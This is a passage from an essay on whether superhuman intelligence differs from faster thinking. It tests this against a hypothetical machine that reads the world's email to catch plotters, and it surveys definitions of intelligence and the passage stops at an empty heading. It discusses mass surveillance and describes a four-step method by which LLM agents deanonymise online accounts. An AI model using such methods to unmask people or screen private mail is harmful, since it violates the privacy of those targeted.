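Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to go with his definition. Each puzzle in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. Facts about the world are little help. In December 2024, a version of OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7% on the first test, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. At first, models scored only a few per cent on a harder version released in March 2025, but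 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 84.6% in February 2026. The third version, from March 2026, consists of small video games without instructions, and the score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. The leading models started below 1%, though the rise in scores on the second version suggests that such scores don't stay low for long.

The puzzles in the final tests were new to the models, and each came with only a few examples. One could say that these results, too, came from computation and practice on similar puzzles, and OpenAI had trained o3 on many of the public ones. But models that had learned from enormous amounts of data had become better at learning from very little, so the two views of intelligence seem less opposed than they did at first. Someone who knows Spanish will learn Italian from fewer lessons than someone who knows only English, and Lenat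 had said much the same about machines. Chollet's definition deducts this advantage, which is fair if the aim is to compare two learners, but the Spanish speaker will still learn Italian sooner.

### Bandwidth and abstraction

Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, has suggested that access to more data could get in the way of thinking. People take in and express information very slowly, though their brains do an enormous amount of processing. Computers exchange data billions of times faster. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), describes his argument that this bottleneck forces people to build deep internal models of the world and of one another, and to think in abstractions. A detective who can read only a few hundred letters needs concepts such as motive and alibi to decide which ones to open, but a machine that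 can read every letter may never need such concepts, and so may never form them.

Finzi and colleagues found something similar in an experiment that limited computation rather than communication. They trained models to predict how a row of black and white cells would change over many steps, with each cell following a simple rule based on its neighbours. Models with too little computing power to follow every step seem to have learned about larger patterns that moved along the row and collided. With enough computing power, a model that worked through the steps one at a time suddenly did better, and it needed a much simpler program. So a machine with more resources can end up with fewer abstractions. However, Finzi and colleagues consider this case unusual and expect that more computation will normally reveal more structure in natural data.

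Genewein and colleagues reply to Lawrence that models trained on human data seem able to understand human abstractions and reason with them, to some degree. A machine can apparently learn the concept of an alibi by reading people who use it, without going through the bottleneck itself. They are unsure whether this is enough, because a machine that inherits its concepts might be unable to form new ones, a possibility that one of them, Alexander Lerchner, calls the abstraction barrier. They think that a modern model trained on just as much data, but with only science from before Newton, would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics.

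A model given only texts from before Newton probably would not arrive at quantum mechanics, but the data processing inequality is enough to explain that. Nobody had yet recorded how electrons behave, so no mind could have worked it out from those texts. Gravity would be a fairer test. Johannes Kepler used Tycho Brahe's measurements of the planets to find that they move in ellipses, and Newton's law explains why they do. If a model with the same measurements never arrived at anything like that law, a lack of data would not explain the failure, and the fault would lie in its thinking.

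Lawrence's argument also assumes that a machine with enough bandwidth can do without abstractions. That seems doubtful if the machine has to search everyone's mail, because Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails in practically every realistic problem. With a concept of what a gang looks like, the machine could work out which mailboxes to compare.

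## Could a machine stop crime by reading everyone's email?

A machine would have to read everyone's email before it could pick out a gang. Radicati Group's *Email Statistics Report, 2024-2028* (2024) forecast 392.5 billion emails a day for 2026, or about 83 for each of 4.73 billion users. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (2015) found that replies averaged 153 words. Half had fewer than 43 words, but a few very long messages raise the average, which determines the total. If replies are typical of email in general, people send about 60 trillion words a day. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English has roughly four tokens for every three words, so the machine would have to read about 80 trillion tokens a day.

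Large AI companies already work on this scale. Google was processing over 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, or about 107 trillion a day, according to its chief executive in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026). ByteDance's model Doubao handles 180 trillion a day, according to Huxiu's *中国日均Token调用量突破500万亿，统计口径与商业价值引发讨论* (2026). China's daily total passed 500 trillion in June, according to TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The world's email would therefore be about three quarters of what Google processes and less than half of what Doubao does.

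These comparisons are rough. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort rather than real use, and Huxiu warns that a broad and a narrow count for the same company can differ almost fourfold. A narrower count for Google covers only the traffic that developers send through its programming interfaces. According to Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, this had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by October, or about 46 trillion a day. All the world's email would be less than twice that. The job may be smaller if the machine can skip spam, which made up 46% of email in 2023 according to EmailTooltester's *How many emails are sent per day*, though attachments would add to it.

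The United States could also afford it. Google and OpenAI have both charged ten cents per million tokens of input for their smallest models. At that price, reading each day's email once would cost about $8 million, or $3 billion a year. The United States spends roughly $100 billion a year on intelligence.

People could also do the reading, in principle. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024) estimates from 190 studies that adults read English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At that speed, about 530 million people reading eight hours a day, seven days a week, could keep up with the world's email. With weekends off, it would take nearly 740 million, about a fifth of the world's workers. A machine that read each message once and reported its contents would do the same work, only faster.

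But reading each message once isn't enough to find plots. "See you Saturday, and bring the bag" means little to someone who hasn't seen the earlier messages. If the machine reread 100 earlier messages with every new one, it would need about 8 quadrillion tokens a day, or 16 times China's total. It could avoid most of that rereading by keeping a short summary of each person's mail, but it would have to choose what to leave out before it was clear which details mattered.

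### A thousand plotters among a billion people

Suppose the machine reads the email of a billion people, 1,000 of whom are planning a serious crime. If it flags 99% of the plotters and 0.1% of everyone else, it will flag 990 plotters and about a million innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand will be correct.

The trouble is the base rate, meaning how common something is in the population before any test. Here it is one in a million. If b is the base rate, d is the share of plotters the machine flags and f is the share of innocent people it flags, the probability that a flagged person is a plotter is

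db / (db + f(1 − b)).

Speed doesn't appear in this formula, so a machine a thousand times faster would produce the same list, only sooner. If it used the extra speed to reassess everyone each day, and made new mistakes each time, it would add as many as a million innocent people to the list every day.

Catching the last ten plotters would hardly change the ratio. For half of the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The machine could achieve this through better judgment or more evidence about each person. With the original error rates, a flag multiplies the odds that someone is a plotter by 990. One flag raises the odds from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and a second flag from an equally accurate but independent test makes them about even. This works only if the two tests don't tend to wrongly flag the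 same people. If the machine reads a thriller writer's drafts twice, it will probably flag the writer twice, but checking whether the writer has bought any explosives would probably clear them. Speed helps somewhat, because a faster machine has time to look for more evidence.

If an officer needed one working day to check each flag, about 4,400 officers could check a million in a year, and some governments might think that worthwhile to prevent nearly a thousand murders. But many of the murders would take place before the police reached the right name, and they would have investigated about a million people for nothing.

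The same machine would do much better with common offences. If one person in a hundred were cheating on their taxes and the error rates stayed the same, about 91% of the flags would be right. Police had a similar advantage in 2020, when French and Dutch investigators broke into EncroChat, an encrypted phone service popular with drug gangs. Many of its users were criminals, and they wrote openly about drugs and killings because they trusted their phones. Europol reported in 2023 that investigators had analysed more than 115 million conversations among over 60,000 users, and that police had arrested 6,558 people.

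### Bulk records and scanned messages

The US National Security Agency (NSA) tried something closer to the case of a billion people. For years it collected records of a large share of the country's phone calls, including numbers, times and durations but not what was said. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, reported on the programme in January 2014, and its chairman presented the report to a committee of Congress in *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014). Despite receiving classified briefings, the board could not identify a single case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

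The email machine would read the contents of messages, so this finding is weaker evidence against it than it might seem. In July 2014 the same board was far more favourable about a programme that collected the contents of messages to and from chosen foreign targets. That programme helped find Najibullah Zazi, who planned to bomb the New York subway. The NSA was already monitoring the email address of an al-Qaeda contact in Pakistan when Zazi wrote to it from Colorado in September 2009 to ask for help with explosives. The analysts didn't have to read everyone's mail to find him. Plotters are far more common among people who write to an al-Qaeda contact than in the general population, so the analysts started with a much higher base rate than the email machine would.

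In Europe, technology companies scan messages for images of child sexual abuse, largely by looking for matches with known images. An American clearing house passes the companies' reports to national police forces. The Irish police received 4,192 reports in 2020, according to figures the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained from them in 2022. They confirmed abuse material in 852, or about 20%, and classed 471 as false alarms. Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports in 2024 and found nothing criminal under German law in about 48% of them.

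So between a fifth and a half of these reports held up, far more than one in a thousand. But an image that investigators have seen before needs much less interpretation than a sentence. The figures also cover only what the companies chose to report and don't include the share of innocent messages that the scanners flag.

### The warning before Tumbler Ridge

The closest thing to the email machine in ordinary use may be software that scans chatbot conversations for violent plans. OpenAI's systems flagged a 25-year-old man who had told ChatGPT in detail how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. An employee reviewed the messages and the company told the FBI, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, a Ukrainian retelling of a report in the German newspaper *Bild*. A court sentenced him to eight years of probation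 and forbade him to contact her or own a gun. He wrote so plainly that any clerk reading the messages would have seen the danger. Nobody can know whether he would have carried out the plan, and the same is true of most crimes that police prevent.

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged another user, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She had described scenes of gun violence over several days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI flagged Canada suspect 8 months before mass shooting*, citing anonymous sources from the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that about a dozen employees debated what to do and some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI banned the account but told nobody outside the company. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) reports its later explanation that the chats had not indicated "an imminent and credible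 risk of serious physical harm to others". The company also said it tries not to over-enforce its rules, because unannounced police visits to people's homes can be distressing.

On 10 February 2026 the user killed eight people, most of them at a school, and then herself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not telling the police. Victims, families and school staff have filed 37 lawsuits, and the government of British Columbia has filed another. The Korean lawyer Jung (2026) notes in a column, *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯*, that OpenAI admits it banned the account and did not report it, but that nobody has yet proved how specific the chats were or whether a report would have prevented the attack.

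The software had read the chats eight months before the shooting, and the employees disagreed about what they meant. Rereading the chats would not obviously have helped them, but other evidence might have. The police knew that the user had a history of mental health problems, and they had once removed guns from her home and later returned them, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reported. Someone who knew about both the chats and the guns would have had a stronger reason to act than either OpenAI or the police had. This supports giving a machine access to more data, though not making it faster. But the argument relies on hindsight, since other people with guns at home write violent things and never hurt anyone.

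Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, makes a similar point in TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. He says current technology can't reliably distinguish between a novelist working out a fictional murder, a scientist studying dangerous germs for safety reasons and someone planning a real crime. He thinks only patterns of behaviour over many sessions can reveal a credible threat. He is probably right, but the Tumbler Ridge chats also took place over several days, and a dozen people still couldn't agree about them.

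OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to police in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for comparison, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so this is roughly one referral for every four million users. The imaginary email machine flags one person in a thousand. OpenAI's threshold spares many innocent people a visit from the police, but it presumably also misses more dangerous people than the machine would.

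### Finding the author of an anonymous account

A machine that reads everyone's email may also have to work out who wrote it, because plotters can use accounts without their real names. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models can do this. They chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent that could search the web a summary of what each user had written. The agent named 226 users correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly declined to guess the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4.

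In a larger experiment, Lermen and colleagues started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the matching accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. Their method has four steps:

- A model summarises what each account reveals about its owner, such as jobs, interests and places.
- A program turns each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and finds the 100 accounts closest to each profile.
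- A model picks the most likely account from those 100, and a stronger model checks the choice.
- The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the method makes no guess if the score is too low.

When Lermen and colleagues set the threshold so that 99% of the guesses were right, the method found 45.1% of the people. An older technique that compares fixed attributes, such as cities and employers, found 0.1%. More reasoning by the model helped only at the strictest settings, where matches had to be more certain. With less reasoning, the method found 36.0% of the people at the 99% threshold, but it did about equally well when only 90% of the guesses had to be right.

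Lermen and colleagues write that the agent does in minutes what could take a human investigator hours. They don't report timing any investigators, so this is an estimate, though a plausible one. They also say that the models don't necessarily exceed human capability, because they use clues a skilled investigator would recognise, but that the cost has changed. If so, the agent would meet the test for being merely fast. They say elsewhere that language models make some attacks possible for the first time, which is consistent if those attacks were impossible for earlier software but not for people. Speed still makes a large practical difference, because a person who spent five minutes on each possible pair of profile and account in the larger experiment would need about 4,000 years of full-time work.

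As Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments probably make the task look easier than it is, because people who link their accounts to their real names are not trying very hard to hide. In most of their tests, everyone they searched for had a matching account, but they also used an experiment on Reddit users to estimate what would happen if hardly anyone did. They calculated that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the method could still find about 9% of the matches, with 90% of its guesses correct.

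If that result holds, the email machine could cope with a low base rate by flagging only near-certain cases. But this requires a false alarm rate of about one in a million, which nobody can confirm without testing millions of innocent people. Lermen and colleagues tested only 5,000 people who had no match. Presumably the method made no false matches among them at the strictest setting. If the true rate were one in 5,000, an experiment of this size would still show no false matches more than a third of the time. At that rate, only about 4% of the guesses would be right.

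### Predicting what people will do

An email about a robbery is evidence of a plan that already exists. But many violent crimes start with an argument, not a plan, and many plans are never carried out. To stop crimes before they happen, the machine would sometimes have to predict what people will do before they decide to do it.

Social scientists have found it very hard to predict how people's lives will turn out. *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020) describes the Fragile Families Challenge, in which 160 teams used data on 4,242 American families to predict how the children and their households would be doing when the children were 15. The teams had 12,942 variables from surveys conducted between the children's birth and age 9. The organisers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing the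 average for everyone and 1 means perfect. The best predictions scored about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for outcomes such as eviction. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries.

More data about each family might have helped. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families for *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks* (2024). They found that some events that shaped the children's lives happened after the last survey, and that the surveys had missed or poorly measured other influences. A mailbox would contain some of what the surveys missed, such as a quarrel with a parent or the loss of a job, but not events that hadn't happened yet.

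Savcisens and colleagues had much more data for *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2023). They trained a model on detailed health and work records from Denmark, a country of about six million people, and used it to predict which people between 35 and 65 would die within four years. It was right about 78% of the time in a sample in which half had died, but far fewer die in the population as a whole. If the true figure were 2%, and the model were right 78% of the time both for people who died and for people who survived, only about 7% of those it picked out would die. The result is impressive, but a police force that used predictions of this quality for similarly rare crimes would mostly investigate the wrong people.

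AI has done better at forecasting public events, such as elections and economic figures. The Forecasting Research Institute compares language models with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. It uses a version of the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best model 0.101. The institute projected from the trend that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a wide margin of error. The models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the comparison, so they may already have caught up.

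This is less relevant to the email machine than it seems. Forecasters usually work on questions that many people have written about, whereas a plot may have left only three ambiguous messages. The Brier score is also a poor guide when events are very rare. A forecaster who gave each of the billion people a zero chance of being a plotter would get an almost perfect score without catching anyone.

### Plotters who expect a reader

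The calculations so far assume that plotters write as they would if nobody were reading, but Zazi wrote in code. His email to Pakistan said "the marriage is ready", which he later told a court meant that he was ready to attack. A machine could not tell from that sentence alone whether he meant an attack or a wedding. The analysts also had the recipient's address and Zazi's questions about chemicals.

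If two robbers agree in a bar that "happy birthday" means midnight, their emails contain no record of the agreement, and no reader could work out the meaning from one message. Repeated use might give them away, because a machine or a clerk with everyone's date of birth could notice someone receiving birthday greetings four times a year. The robbers could then choose a phrase that suits any day of the year, or stop using email. If half of the 1,000 plotters did that, the machine would catch 495 plotters and still flag a million innocent people.

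Plotters can change their habits quickly. When EncroChat's operators realised in June 2020 that someone had broken into the service, they told users to throw their phones away. The police had learned so much because the users didn't know anyone was reading, an advantage that an email machine everybody knew about would soon lose. The machine would also learn mainly from plotters the police had caught, who are probably more careless than the rest. Innocent people would write differently too. TechCentral.ie mentions the fear that constant monitoring would discourage people from using chatbots for mental health support, in which case some of the most useful warnings would never reach the machine.

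### Which parts are only reading

A machine might read the message "It's on for Saturday. Bring the big bag, and not a word to Dad." It could translate the message, identify the sender and find every other message about Saturday. This is only reading, and a large staff of clerks could do it. To decide whether the message is about a robbery or a surprise party, the machine has to understand something about people. A detective would consider what else ought to be true in each case and look for evidence of it before approaching anyone. A party would probably leave a guest list and a cake order, while a robbery might leave questions about when a shop takes its cash to the bank.

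Current language models can do a good deal of this, but a machine that judged every message as well as a good detective would still be only fast. Most people on its list would be innocent unless a detective with only the mail would wrongly accuse fewer than about one person in a million. Nobody has measured that rate. The debate at OpenAI, where a dozen people could not agree about one user, doesn't suggest that people judge text that reliably.

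This makes it harder to accept both of Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello's claims, that the email machine may well come to exist and that it would have no fundamentally new functionality. Both could be true for common crimes, or for plotters who write in plain words to a known address. But to pick a thousand careful plotters out of a billion people from their mail alone, and usually be right, a machine would probably have to judge the same evidence much better than detectives can.

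## What would a better mind have that a faster one lacks?

Bringsjord, Bringsjord and Bello wrote that they had searched the writings of people who expect the Singularity and found no account of how superhuman intelligence differs from human intelligence. Several accounts existed by 2012, including one in the same book as their chapter. To support the case for the Singularity, an account has to describe a difference that extra speed alone would not produce, and it should also lead to a sensible judgment of the email machine.

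In 2003 Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed that being intelligent simply means doing very well on every accepted intelligence test for people, including tests of creativity and mechanical ability. One could add that a machine is superhuman if it beats everyone on all of these tests. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, objected that a computer might score well with a set of special programs, such as one for number sequences and another for verbal analogies, and be hopeless at everything else.

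### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence, as EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it, is at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent". *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's guide to the book, compares the three forms to the ways a better baker might bake a cake faster, bake more cakes or bake better cakes.

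About 530 million people reading eight hours a day could keep up with the world's email, and so could one person reading day and night at 175 million times the normal speed. But neither would be good at finding a plot spread over five mailboxes. Speeding up a mind does not enlarge its memory, so the fast reader, who would live through nearly 480,000 years of reading for each day's mail, would forget the first mailbox long before opening the last. Among the 530 million, somebody would have read each mailbox recently, but probably nobody would have read all five. Both could manage with a good filing system. A mind that could consider all the mailboxes at once would not need one, even if it judged single messages no better than they did.

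Bostrom's main evidence that minds differ in more than their speed and how many work together comes from animals. Elephants and chimpanzees have no complex language, make few long-term plans and can do little abstract reasoning. Like the example of the fast-thinking dog, this suggests that they lack something other than speed. Bostrom adds that elephant and whale brains probably have more raw computing power than human brains. Group size doesn't explain the difference either, since small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers talk and plan as well as anyone.

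An African elephant's brain has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human brain, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which mainly helps control movement. The cerebral cortex, which does most of the processing for language and planning, has about 5.6 billion neurons in an elephant and 16 billion in a person. Elephants may therefore have too little capacity in the cortex, which makes them weaker evidence that intelligence takes more than capacity.

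Bostrom's other evidence is that some people of normal intelligence can't recognise a familiar tune, and others can't recognise faces. They lack some specialised circuitry that most people have, rather than speed or general intelligence. Bostrom infers that there may be useful talents that no human has. If everyone were face-blind, nobody would know that the ability to recognise faces was missing.

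Face-blind people often recognise others by hair, voice or clothes. This is slower, and it fails when a friend gets a haircut, no matter how long the face-blind person looks. A machine with a talent for recognising conspirators comparable to ordinary face recognition would be more than fast at that job if it avoided mistakes that detectives kept making even with unlimited time. But Bostrom argues only that such talents are possible, and *Superintelligence 5* leaves listing some to its readers as a research project. The 2012 authors would presumably reply that they were looking for exactly such a list.

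Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually develop the others. If so, the differences between them would matter most at the beginning.

### The Legg-Hutter score

Legg and Hutter give a more exact account, which does not depend on human tests. They turned Hutter's preferred definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's score is

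Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ in a set E. The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent. Mathematically, it is a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess. E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
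- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Each extra bit halves it, so an environment of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits has a weight of about a millionth.

The weights give higher scores to agents that try simple explanations first. If a test asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6 and 8, people answer 10, although a more complicated formula also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

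Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has a very low score because it can only play chess, which is complex enough to have a tiny weight. A machine that could only search email would do badly for the same reason. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable explanation of what it has seen and chooses the action with the best expected result.

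The score leaves out both of the email machine's advantages, speed and access to data. The environment waits for the agent to act, so a machine that takes a century over each action scores the same as one that chooses the same actions in a second. Speed can still help indirectly, because the formula treats a chess program that finds better moves on a faster computer as a different agent. Access to data doesn't count because the mail reaches the agent as observations from the environment. A machine that had read the mail beforehand would start with an advantage, which is why Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison between AIXI and a trained model would give AIXI the same training data.

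Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing costs out of their definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain was smaller. They answer Block's lookup table argument in a similar way, saying they would not care how inefficient a table was if it really did work well in a huge range of environments.

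Their account meets the chapter's requirement of a difference in functions, since two agents can have different scores only if they are different functions from past events to actions. The score measures what an agent does on its own, not what it could do with someone else's instructions, so it can rank Newton above an average adult, which a comparison of what each could compute in principle can't do.

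Finding out anyone's score is much harder. No program can calculate K in general, and the ranking of two agents can change with the programming language used to measure complexity. Legg and Hutter admit that people might not score especially high compared with some learning programs. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) points out that the 16 or so environments of up to four bits would have about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was careless with very simple tasks would do badly. The formula therefore defines what it would mean for a machine to surpass people, but nobody can yet use it to show that one has.

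### Charging for time and computing

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also thought that a measure of intelligence should include time. They asked how a very slow agent could be as intelligent as a very quick one that got the same results. They also worried that ignoring time would make intelligent systems seem easier to build than they are, since a program that tried every possibility would be good enough.

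One of Hernández-Orallo and Dowe's tests gives the agent a fixed amount of real time in each environment. If the test added up the rewards, an agent barely better than chance could win by acting very often, so they average the rewards instead. But then an agent could act at random until it got lucky and stop while its average was high. To prevent this, they count only a share of the agent's actions, equal to the share of the time that had passed when it last acted. If an agent took ten actions in the first 6 seconds of a minute and then stopped, only its first reward would count.

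Another version of the test adapts to whoever takes it. It starts with very simple environments and very short times, perhaps a millionth of a second. It then allows more and more time, becoming harder when the agent succeeds and easier when it fails. In principle, it could measure a fast program, a person and a chimpanzee on the same scale.

On a timed test, the email machine would get credit for warning people before a robbery if its warnings were better than guesses. A machine that flagged people at random would score about zero at any speed. A timed test seems to capture what people want from a crime-fighting machine better than either the Legg-Hutter score, which ignores deadlines, or a simple measure of speed.

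In their chapter *Intelligence Explosion*, from the same 2012 book that describes the email machine, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon described intelligence as an agent's power to achieve its goals across many domains, divided by the resources it uses. They added that a better definition might average performance over a standard set of environments, with a penalty for resource use.

The result then depends on which resource one counts. Reading each day's email once would cost the machine about $8 million at the prices given earlier, while 530 million clerks would cost $530 million even at a dollar a day each. If one counts money, the machine would be at least 66 times as intelligent as the clerks, though it might understand the letters no better. But a detective who solves a case from a dozen letters would far surpass a machine that needs a billion mailboxes if one counts data instead. Legg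 and Hutter's rat is a good reason to be suspicious of both results. Efficiency is valuable and may be a sign of a good method, but a mind that uses fewer resources isn't necessarily better.

### Tens of thousands of experts

In a Google DeepMind report of June 2026, Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the Legg-Hutter score as an informal guide to what superintelligence means. They also set a more concrete standard based on human organisations. To meet it, a machine would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem, and finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time. It would have to do this in virtually every field that people care about.

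The experts may use only the technology of 2010. Otherwise, they could spend their ten years building a superintelligence and then have it solve the problem.

Much of this standard is about scale. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years do 200,000 years of work. If a machine were only as good as one expert, 200,000 copies could do the same amount in a year, and so could 2,000 copies that ran 100 times faster. Adding a few more copies would be enough to outdo the experts, as long as the work divided easily, and no copy would need an idea that an expert couldn't have had.

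Quality of thought matters when adding workers doesn't help. If 20,000 experts would fail because the solution needs an idea that none of them is likely to have, more workers of the same ability would probably fail too. Genewein and colleagues compare the machine with the best that people could achieve, whether through a large group or a single outstanding person, so the machine can't win merely because large groups are inefficient.

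A commenter in the discussion of *Superintelligence 5* argued that science long ago reached the point where employing more scientists produced hardly any more important advances. Using four lists of such advances, the commenter estimated that the number per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000. Others replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. A physicist who worked on graphene said that each experiment had to be far more complicated than the last. The estimate is rough, and lists of great discoveries may favour old ones. But on either explanation, copying an ordinary expert many times would not produce proportionally more advances.

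The email machine could easily beat the experts at finding plots. If 20,000 people read email for eight hours every day for ten years, they would read about 8 trillion words, which is what the world sends in a little over three hours. The keyword searches of 2010 would help them, but a machine that read everything would almost certainly find more plots, even if it judged each message slightly worse. It would still fall short of DeepMind's standard, because it can do only one job.

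Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, under which a system is superintelligent if adding a large group of people to it makes virtually no difference. They decided against it partly because it might set the bar much higher, and because it could mislead readers into expecting people to become obsolete, when a machine would still need people to tell it which results were worth having. Still, it might be the more revealing test for the email machine. Twenty thousand detectives could add almost nothing to how much it reads. But if they improved its list of suspects, for example by noticing that one was a thriller writer, they would be adding judgment the machine lacked.

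### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a machine could have a qualitatively better mind than a person's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes his reply, from *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch answers that if the brain lacks only speed and memory, computers can supply them, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If Rees means that people could never understand something even with such help, Deutsch thinks this amounts to claiming that the world has no explanation, which is much like appealing to the supernatural.

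Deutsch calls people universal explainers because he thinks they can come to understand anything that anyone can. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, traces this claim to the Church-Turing thesis and quotes his conclusion that "there can be only one type of person". If he is right, a machine that could create explanations would also be a person, and could surpass other people only in speed and memory.

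If Deutsch is right, the 2012 paper's claim that the email machine has no fundamentally new functionality is correct, but the same is true of every machine anyone could build. Good's ultraintelligent machine would still be possible, since a universal explainer with enough speed and memory might surpass everyone at every intellectual activity. Premise 4, which requires an ultraintelligent machine to have fundamentally new functionality, would therefore be false.

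The difficult step is from computing to understanding. A person can carry out any program by hand, but Searle's Chinese room suggests that they can follow the steps without understanding what the steps achieve. In the discussion of *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter objects that people aren't even universal computers in the full sense, because their memory is finite and nobody can wipe a brain and reload it. If some habits of thought are built in, people may never get beyond them. The commenter adds that a limit on how much a mind can hold also limits which theories it can consider, so a difference in quantity becomes a difference in quality. Machines are finite too, but their limits may be less strict.

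The philosopher Colin McGinn offered a more general reply in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts don't let it grasp that theory. Monkeys can grasp things that rats can't, and people can grasp things that monkeys can't, so it would be surprising if people could grasp everything. McGinn thought that the link between the brain and consciousness might be one thing they can't. He believed the link had a natural explanation, not a supernatural one, and that a different kind of mind might find it easy. Deutsch's charge therefore doesn't seem to apply to McGinn, because an explanation can exist without being available to every mind.

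McGinn's view is very hard to test. Failing to solve a problem for centuries doesn't prove that people never will, and nobody can give an example of an idea that people can't have. Deutsch can also reply that language and science make people different from monkeys in the way that matters.

Part of the disagreement is about how much help a person can have and still count as understanding something. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The computer checked nearly 2,000 cases. Mathematicians can understand the method and check any single case, but nobody can hold the whole proof in mind. One could say that people understand the proof with a computer's help, or that they only know that it works. The same question would arise if the email machine gave a detective a million pages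 of reasons for suspecting someone.

### The squirrel's memory

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argues on his website, The Technium, that intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, which hardly any person could do, yet nobody concludes that squirrels are more intelligent than people. Kelly thinks the whole discussion starts from a mistake, and he criticises Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line from a small animal up to a genius, as if it were loudness in decibels. That picture makes it easy to imagine the line continuing far beyond the genius.

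Some minds can't be ranked. A machine that reads all email would have a far better memory than any detective, but a detective might be better at calming down a man who had threatened his neighbour. Asking which of them is more intelligent overall may be pointless.

We can call a machine ultraintelligent without measuring intelligence on a single scale. A horse is bigger than a cat in height, length and weight, so we can call it bigger without deciding how much each measurement matters. Good's definition works the same way, because it requires a machine to surpass people at all intellectual activities. Chalmers also gives an argument for the Singularity that doesn't depend on a single measure of intelligence.

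Kelly's stronger objection is that no design can be best at everything, because being good in one respect usually means being worse in another. This is plausible for brains, which have to fit inside a skull and run on about 20 watts. It is less convincing for a machine that can fill several buildings and use a separate program for each job. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what one would expect if trade-offs were as strict as Kelly suggests.

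### Capacity and kind

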